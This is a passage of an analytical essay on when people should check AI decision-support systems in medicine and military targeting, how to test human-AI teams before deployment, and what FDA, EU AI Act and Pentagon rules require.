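The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial therefore rules out an increase of 20%, the limit the researchers set in advance, but doesn't show that AI reduces these cancers. The rise in the share of cancers caught was statistically significant. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, and many Swedish regions have begun to adopt the method.

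In the eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, radiologists overlooked many cancers that the AI had not marked. The same could happen when a single radiologist reads a mammogram with a low score and no marks. The MASAI results make this less worrying, because if it did happen in the trial, other gains made up for it.

But MASAI doesn't show whether the radiologists were necessary, because at least one of them read every mammogram. The trial shows that software can direct radiologists' attention well, but it introduced the sorting and the marks together, so it can't show how much each contributed. In *ScreenTrustCAD*, another screening study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI could send a case to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this did better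 than two radiologists alone.

### What average accuracy leaves out

One reason to keep a person, even if they are less accurate on average, is that the system's average comes from its test cases, and the next case may differ from those. Wu and colleagues had physicians change details of their cases in ways that should not have affected the right treatment, and every model they tested scored lower on the changed versions. They did not give the changed cases to physicians, so we don't know whether physicians would also have scored lower. People also struggle with unfamiliar cases. A person helps here only if they notice that a case is unusual and can find out more about it.

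A stronger reason to keep human judgement is that the system's inputs may be wrong. A perfect analysis of the outdated database entry for the school at Minab would still have led to the wrong target, while a person who looked at a recent image could have seen the playground. In war, the enemy also tries to corrupt the inputs. In comments published with the report *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns that deception can quickly make a system's training data obsolete. Accuracy in tests may then be a poor guide to accuracy in battle.

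In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) see the person as a safeguard against mistakes that software makes and people would not. For instance, researchers have found images that people recognise easily but software gets badly wrong. Amoroso and colleagues apply this to nuclear warning, where a missile usually arrives less than 30 minutes after launch. AI might detect a launch sooner, but officers would have to confirm it, because one rare false alarm could start a nuclear war. Checking could use up all the time AI had saved.

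The right treatment also depends on the patient's values. Suppose surgery gives a patient a 90% chance of surviving five years but often causes incontinence, while monitoring gives an 87% chance without that harm. Even if a system can estimate these numbers better than any surgeon, the estimates alone don't determine which option is better for this patient. The patient has to weigh the higher chance of survival against the risk of incontinence. A doctor can help by asking what matters to the patient, although software could ask too, and a rushed doctor may assume the answer.

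Accountability is a weaker reason for having a person review every case. Someone must answer for a harmful decision, but that could be the hospital director who chose the system and set its limits. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that current law does not require doctors to follow a system merely because it is more accurate on average, and that they should not be liable for using their discretion reasonably and openly. That legal position protects a doctor who overrides the system for a good reason, but it doesn't show that such overrides help patients overall.

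### What the law of war asks of people

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that people must make the judgements required by the law of war, however accurate the system is. That law requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians (distinction) and forbids attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage (proportionality). In the ICRC's view, the people who make these judgements and their commanders remain responsible for them. They may use software to inform their decisions, but relying on a single system's output is unlikely to meet their duty to assess information from all available sources.

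Someone could reply that states should change the law if software would save more civilians. This argument has some force for the principle of distinction. Whether a building is a school is a question of fact, and if software with good inputs answered it correctly more often than officers did, insisting on the officers' answer would kill people.

The argument from accuracy is much weaker for proportionality. There is no agreed number of civilian deaths that destroying a radar would justify, so nobody can test whether software gets the answer right. Developers could train the software to match the judgements of experienced commanders, but then it would only reproduce their view of what is excessive. People would still be making the moral judgement, but earlier and without knowing the circumstances of the attack.

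### When the check is only nominal

Even someone who accepts all these reasons can object that, in practice, human checks often do nothing or do harm. Suppose a system is right in 9,800 of 10,000 decisions. A reviewer catches half of its 200 mistakes but also overrides 3% of its right answers. The reviewer prevents 100 mistakes and adds 294, raising the total from 200 to 394. If these are decisions about who needs emergency surgery, the check causes more deaths than it prevents. It would be worth having only if the mistakes it caught were about three times as harmful as those it added, or if the reviewer overrode only about 1% of the right answers.

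Requiring a human decision can also leave patients untreated while they wait. Many patients can't see a specialist soon, so Wu and colleagues compare following an AI system's advice with doing nothing. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of their cases, while following the advice directly could have done so in 2.9% to 24.6%, depending on the system. These figures are experts' ratings of possible harm, not outcomes in real patients. Still, a rule that every plan must wait for a specialist could put patients at greater risk than following the AI's advice would.

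In war, a nominal human check can make an attack look more careful than it was. Amoroso and colleagues cite *+972 Magazine*'s reporting on Israeli targeting in Gaza. An unnamed source told the magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by the AI system Lavender, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military disputes the magazine's account of how it used the system. If the source is right, such a check could not catch a man wrongly marked as a fighter.

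The ICRC does not defend checks like this. It wants users to have enough time to deliberate, another source to compare the output with, and a practical chance to reject it. It also notes that slowing down, which soldiers call tactical patience, is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties.

Reviewing 10,000 outputs for 20 seconds each takes about 56 hours. In the same time, reviewers could examine 167 of them for 20 minutes each. A hospital could choose the 167 where a mistake is most likely or most dangerous and let the software handle the rest, if tests showed that patients did better that way. Under the ICRC's reading of the law, an armed force choosing targets could not do the same. It would have to add reviewers or attack fewer targets.

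## What should be shown before such a system is used on real cases?

Developers usually report how often a model was right when it classified past cases by itself. That figure doesn't predict how accurate decisions made with the model will be, because in daily use people choose what the model analyses and then decide whether to believe the result. A hospital or an armed force therefore has to test the person and the system together.

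### Why the model's accuracy is not enough

In *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules* (2025), Edström, Makouei and colleagues had 20 operators in Copenhagen scan the same five patients, each with a thyroid lump. Eight operators were medical students, three were first-year trainees in ear, nose and throat surgery, and nine were senior trainees who used ultrasound every week. Each operator graded the lump, picked one frame for software called S-Detect to analyse, and graded the lump again after seeing its answer. The researchers worked out whether each grading called for a biopsy and compared the result with the view of three experts.

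The operators' average accuracy was 69.8% before they saw S-Detect's answer and 69.2% after. Eleven biopsy recommendations changed, four from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong. The software's own accuracy, judged against laboratory results, ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who did the scanning, and it recognised the one cancer in only 15% of scans. Earlier studies had found that S-Detect helped junior doctors, but in those studies very experienced operators had taken and selected the images.

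Five patients are too few to show how well S-Detect would work in a clinic, and the 15% figure comes from a single tumour. With five scans each, operators got between two and five right answers (40% to 100%). That spread could be luck, so it doesn't show that some operators were consistently better at getting right answers from the software. The senior trainees got no more right answers than the students. But the software's answer for the same patient clearly depended on the scan, which a test on stored images can't reveal.

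Two equally accurate models can also differ in how much they help. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, asked 421 Americans to estimate house prices, then let them revise their estimates after seeing a model's. One model used six features of each house, including two that the researchers had disguised so participants couldn't interpret them. The other used only the four that participants understood. Both models were off by about 14% on average.

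The first model reduced participants' average error by 6.2 percentage points and the second by 6.0, a difference that could be noise. When the display also highlighted the features from which the model had learned something people had missed, the first model reduced error by 6.9 points and the second by 5.3. The researchers had designed the task to produce such a difference, and the participants were not professionals. Still, a buyer comparing only the two models' accuracy would have had no reason to prefer the first.

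### Five tests, in order

No single test covers everything that can go wrong, so it makes sense to run the cheapest and safest tests first and expose real people to the system only after it has passed them.

| Test | What it can detect | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Model on past cases | Errors, poor calibration, groups of cases the model handles badly | How people will use the output, and what inputs they will supply |
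| Professionals with seeded errors | How often wrong outputs mislead people and right ones help them | Habits that form over months of real work |
| Silent running | Missing or late data, the number of alerts, accuracy on current local cases | Any effect on decisions |
| Controlled trial | Whether patients do better | Very rare harms, and the effects of later versions |
| Monitoring | Decline over time, and some rare failures | What would have happened without the system |

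A test on past cases is only as good as its data. Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, advise developers to keep each patient's images together in either the training set or the test set, and to test the model on data from hospitals and periods not included in its training data. They describe a model tested twice on the same 100 slides of thyroid cells. It ranked a cancerous sample above a harmless one 97.8% of the time with scanner images and 89.5% of the time with smartphone photographs.

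The recorded answers can also mislead. Surgeons mostly remove lumps that already look suspicious, so the cases with the most certain diagnoses are not typical of the patients who come to a clinic. In targeting, the recorded answer may be wrong. A test that used the American target database as its answer key would have marked a model correct for calling the school at Minab a naval site.

Past cases can also show whether a model provides information that the staff don't already have. Guo and colleagues compared five image models with radiologists' written reports on the same chest X-rays, judging both against blood tests for heart problems. Every model contained information that the reports lacked, and vice versa. A hospital could run this check on its own files before any doctor uses the software.

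Before the system is used on real cases, professionals should work through test cases that contain planted mistakes, including wrong labels, missing alerts and outdated inputs. The mistakes should be about as rare as they will be in use, because people may check less when errors are rare. This makes the test expensive because it requires many participants. If the system is wrong in 2% of cases, a radiologist who reads 200 cases sees only four errors, so it takes 25 radiologists to produce 100 encounters with an error. If they accept half of those errors, the true acceptance rate is probably between about 40% and 60%, or in a wider range if the radiologists differ a lot. A tester could save money by using a higher error rate for most participants and a realistic one for the rest, to see whether the rate changes how they behave.

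Most published research on clinicians is of this experimental kind. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) screened 5,850 articles and found 45 studies that met its criteria, including a minimum of 30 participants. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinics, and only one followed clinicians' use of the system over time. Twelve used simulated AI, and three used language models. The search ended in May 2025, so it missed the most recent trials.

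The results also varied too much for a hospital to assume they apply to its own display. Of 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. Jackson and colleagues recommend measuring the clinicians alone, the AI alone and the two together, along with clinicians' trust in the AI and how often they follow it. Only five of the 45 studies measured attitudes, actions and performance together.

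**Silent running** comes next. The software analyses live cases, but the staff who make the decisions can't see its output. This shows whether data arrive on time, how many alerts a ward would receive, and how accurate the model is on current patients. It also provides unaided staff judgements to compare with the model's answers. An armed force could do the same by running the software on current intelligence without letting its nominations reach the target list.

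A controlled trial should show that the system improves patients' health, because better diagnosis doesn't always do so. Some thyroid cancers would never have harmed the patient, so software that finds more of them may lead to operations that do more harm than good. Li and Wang note that one well-known model reduced biopsies in a simulation, not in actual patients. A trial should therefore count unnecessary procedures, complications and delayed diagnoses. It may be best to randomly assign whole wards rather than individual patients, because a doctor who has used the software for one patient may treat the next one differently even without it.

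Such trials have to be large. The Swedish MASAI trial included more than 100,000 women and still couldn't show whether AI reduced the number of cancers that appeared between screenings. Armed forces often don't learn what they hit, so they could instead assign displays at random in exercises where the referees know what every object is.

**Monitoring.** A system that passes can still get worse when a hospital buys new scanners or an enemy changes tactics. Li and Wang recommend deciding before deployment how much decline will trigger action and how to return to an earlier version. CSET recommends that military units using decision support be recertified regularly and report AI mistakes as they report other mishaps. Earlier test results may not hold after a software update, so each new version should go through at least the first two tests again.

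### The record for each case

Each of these tests needs some of the same four facts about a case, and monitoring needs all of them.

| Record | Example | What nobody can tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| First judgement | "Probably benign, 15% chance of cancer" | Whether the system changed the person's mind |
| Output shown | "Suspicious", with a heatmap, version 3.1 | What the person was reacting to |
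| Final decision | Biopsy | Whether the person followed the system |
| Outcome | Cancer, confirmed after six days | Who was right |

With all four, a hospital can sort its cases by whether the system's output was right or wrong and whether the doctor followed or overrode it. It can also separate mistakes that the system caused from mistakes the doctor would have made anyway. In the ultrasound experiment, the final decisions showed that the operators were right about 69% of the time, but the first judgements were needed to identify the seven correct recommendations that operators had abandoned.

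The record should contain what the person saw, since a display may round the model's score, convert it to a colour or hide it. It should also include the time and the age of the inputs. The hospital can follow up a random sample of patients sent home to find out their outcomes. If recording a first judgement for every case takes too long, a random sample of cases is enough, and an emergency team can record first judgements in simulations.

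### What 300 trials without a failure can prove

Suppose a system completes 300 test cases without a serious failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would still have about a 5% chance of such a clean result:

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049

If a system completes 300 test trials without a failure, testers can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is no more than 1%, but not that it is much lower. In general, the upper limit after n trials without a failure is about 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 such trials. A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%.

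An error rate of 1% may be tolerable in draft letters to patients, but in a list of 1,000 targets it would mean ten wrong targets.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the cases the system will meet. The ultrasound experiment had about 100 scans but only five patients, so it is very weak evidence about how the system would perform on a sixth. Similarly, results on 300 common tumours are weak evidence about performance on a rare one. If a hospital sees 20 sepsis cases a month and wants the 1% limit to apply to sepsis, it would have to run the system silently for 15 months.

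### Is the display poor, or is the user misreading it?

When a test gives disappointing results, the designer needs to know whether the display lacked the necessary information or the users failed to make good use of it. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, separate the two by calculating how well an imaginary perfect user would do. This user knows how often each display goes with each outcome, and always chooses the action with the best expected result. If the tester counts harm, the benchmark is:

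least possible harm = average, over everything the display can show, of the lowest expected harm of any action

No real user who has only the display can do better than this on average.

In an invented example, a clinic sees 1,000 patients with skin lesions and must decide whom to biopsy. A missed cancer counts as 10 units of harm and a needless biopsy as 1. A well-calibrated model sorts the patients into three groups.

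| Chance of cancer | Patients | Cancers | Harm if nobody has a biopsy | Harm if everyone does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800 | 8 | 80 | 792 |
| 20% | 150 | 30 | 300 | 120 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 300 | 20 |

With no display, the clinic has to treat all the patients alike, and its best choice is to biopsy nobody, for a total harm of 680. If a display shows the percentages, a perfect user biopsies the 20% and 60% groups, and the harm falls to 80 + 120 + 20 = 220. If a display shows only the label "suspicious", and only for the 60% group, a perfect user can't tell the 20% patients from the 1% patients. The best choice is then to biopsy only the labeled patients, for a harm of 80 + 300 + 20 = 400.

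Suppose the clinic tests both displays, and the doctors in both groups biopsy only the 60% patients. The harm is 400 either way, so the displays would look equally good in an ordinary comparison. But the doctors who saw the label did as well as anyone could with it, and more training wouldn't help them. The doctors who saw the percentages could have reduced the harm by another 180, so their display is worth keeping, and the clinic should find out why they didn't use it well.

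Asking the doctors for their own estimate of the chance of cancer would help. If they give about the same estimate for the 1% and 20% patients, they haven't taken in the number. If they write "20%" and still decline the biopsy, they understood the number and may have a good reason for declining. Declining at 20% makes sense if a missed cancer is less than four times as bad as a needless biopsy, so the clinic should ask whether the doctors weigh those two harms differently than it does before it calls them biased.

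Researchers often don't give study participants enough information to work out the best decision. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, examined 39 studies that claimed to have found biased decisions, and only 10 had done so.

Doctors also know things that aren't on the display, so a doctor who has examined the lesion could do better than the label's limit of 400. In their 2024 framework for measuring reliance, Guo and colleagues therefore give the perfect user the person's first judgement as well as the information on the display. They also warn against estimating the benchmark with hindsight. If every case is unique, a computer can match each one to its known outcome and make the perfect user look infallible. To avoid this, Guo and colleagues group similar cases and check the result on cases left out of the calculation.

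Guo and colleagues' method changes how to interpret some earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Even a perfect user could barely have beaten the AI alone, so no display could have made people much better than the AI. In another, with law school admission questions, the original researchers suspected that people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that the overall amount of reliance did little to reduce performance, and that most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

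The method can also reveal information that people ignored. Guo and colleagues (2025) reanalysed an experiment on spotting faked videos. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the useful information available, but the decisions of people who had seen those predictions contained only about 30%.

Designers can run part of this calculation before recruiting participants. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) sets an upper limit on how much an explanation could improve decisions. If even a perfect user would gain little from the explanation, designers can skip the experiment.

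The benchmark requires an answer key and an agreed weight for each mistake. An article in War on the Rocks describes a hypothetical lawful strike on an enemy commander that would probably wreck secret ceasefire talks. Tests can measure how often officers identify such a commander correctly, but there is no answer key for whether to strike.

### What current rules require

Rules in the United States and Europe ask for parts of this evidence, but none of the three compared here requires the whole sequence.

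| | FDA guidance on clinical decision support | EU AI Act, Article 14 | US Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Software that supports health professionals | High-risk AI systems, including many medical devices | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems |
| Main demand on human control | To escape regulation as a device, software must let the professional review the basis of its advice | People must be able to understand, override and stop the system | Commanders and operators must be able to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force |
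| Position in December 2026 | In use since January, not binding | Not yet applicable | In force, but doesn't cover decision support |

Software is exempt from FDA regulation as a medical device only if it meets four legal criteria. The fourth is that professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. The current FDA guidance, dated 29 January 2026, recommends that developers describe in plain language the data behind the model and the results of clinical validation. It also recommends that the software flag missing or corrupted inputs for the individual patient.

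According to the FDA, software for urgent decisions can't meet this criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time for such a review. A program that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours therefore remains a device, while one that estimates long-term risk may not be regulated. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical".

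The FDA's criterion concerns what professionals could review, but they may still miss errors. In an earlier experiment, dermatologists could read the passages behind the software's answers and still often accepted wrong ones. The FDA says some developers may need usability testing to show that they meet the criterion. A good way to do this would be to insert errors deliberately and measure how often professionals catch them.

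Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to interpret the output, disregard it, stop the system and stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since the physicians who did badly with planted errors had completed a 20-hour course on AI.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the technical standards that companies need to show compliance weren't ready. Li and Wang point out that existing medical-device law applies in the meantime. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used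 exclusively for military purposes.

### The military gap and the need for speed

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive doesn't cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. Its testing requirements can therefore apply to a missile that selects its own target, but not to a program that recommends the same target to an officer. Officers must still obey the law of war, but that law doesn't specify how developers should test a display.

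Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive. They propose that a named person be accountable for each attack that involves AI-generated targets, and that operators carefully review every such target at each stage. The Pentagon would also keep human-readable logs, review the software's legality as it does for weapons, and test the software in realistic simulations, including under time pressure. The logs and simulations would provide much of the evidence described above. The operators' reviews would help less if they all read the same outdated record, and the named person can't correct an error that isn't visible on the display.

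The main objection is that checks slow decisions, and a slower force may lose. An article in *War on the Rocks* concludes that armed forces can't keep their present form of oversight at a pace of a thousand strikes in 24 hours, which leaves about 86 seconds for each decision. It proposes redesigning oversight, for example by having AI challenge each recommended target on legal, ethical and strategic grounds.

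The figure of 86 seconds is based on one team making every decision in turn. Twenty teams working in parallel would have almost 29 minutes for each decision. More teams would require more money and trained people, but a shortage of staff is a different problem from a shortage of time. Officers can also check many of the targets in a planned opening attack weeks in advance, because they are fixed buildings.

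The objection is much stronger when a missile is approaching a ship, but it applies to checks made during combat, and most of the tests described here happen beforehand. An operator with seconds to decide can't review the basis of a recommendation, so earlier tests are almost the only evidence that it can be trusted. Testing can still delay an urgent software update in wartime. A force could shorten that delay by keeping a fixed set of difficult cases with known answers, running every update on them overnight, and having a few crews try the new display before the rest receive it.
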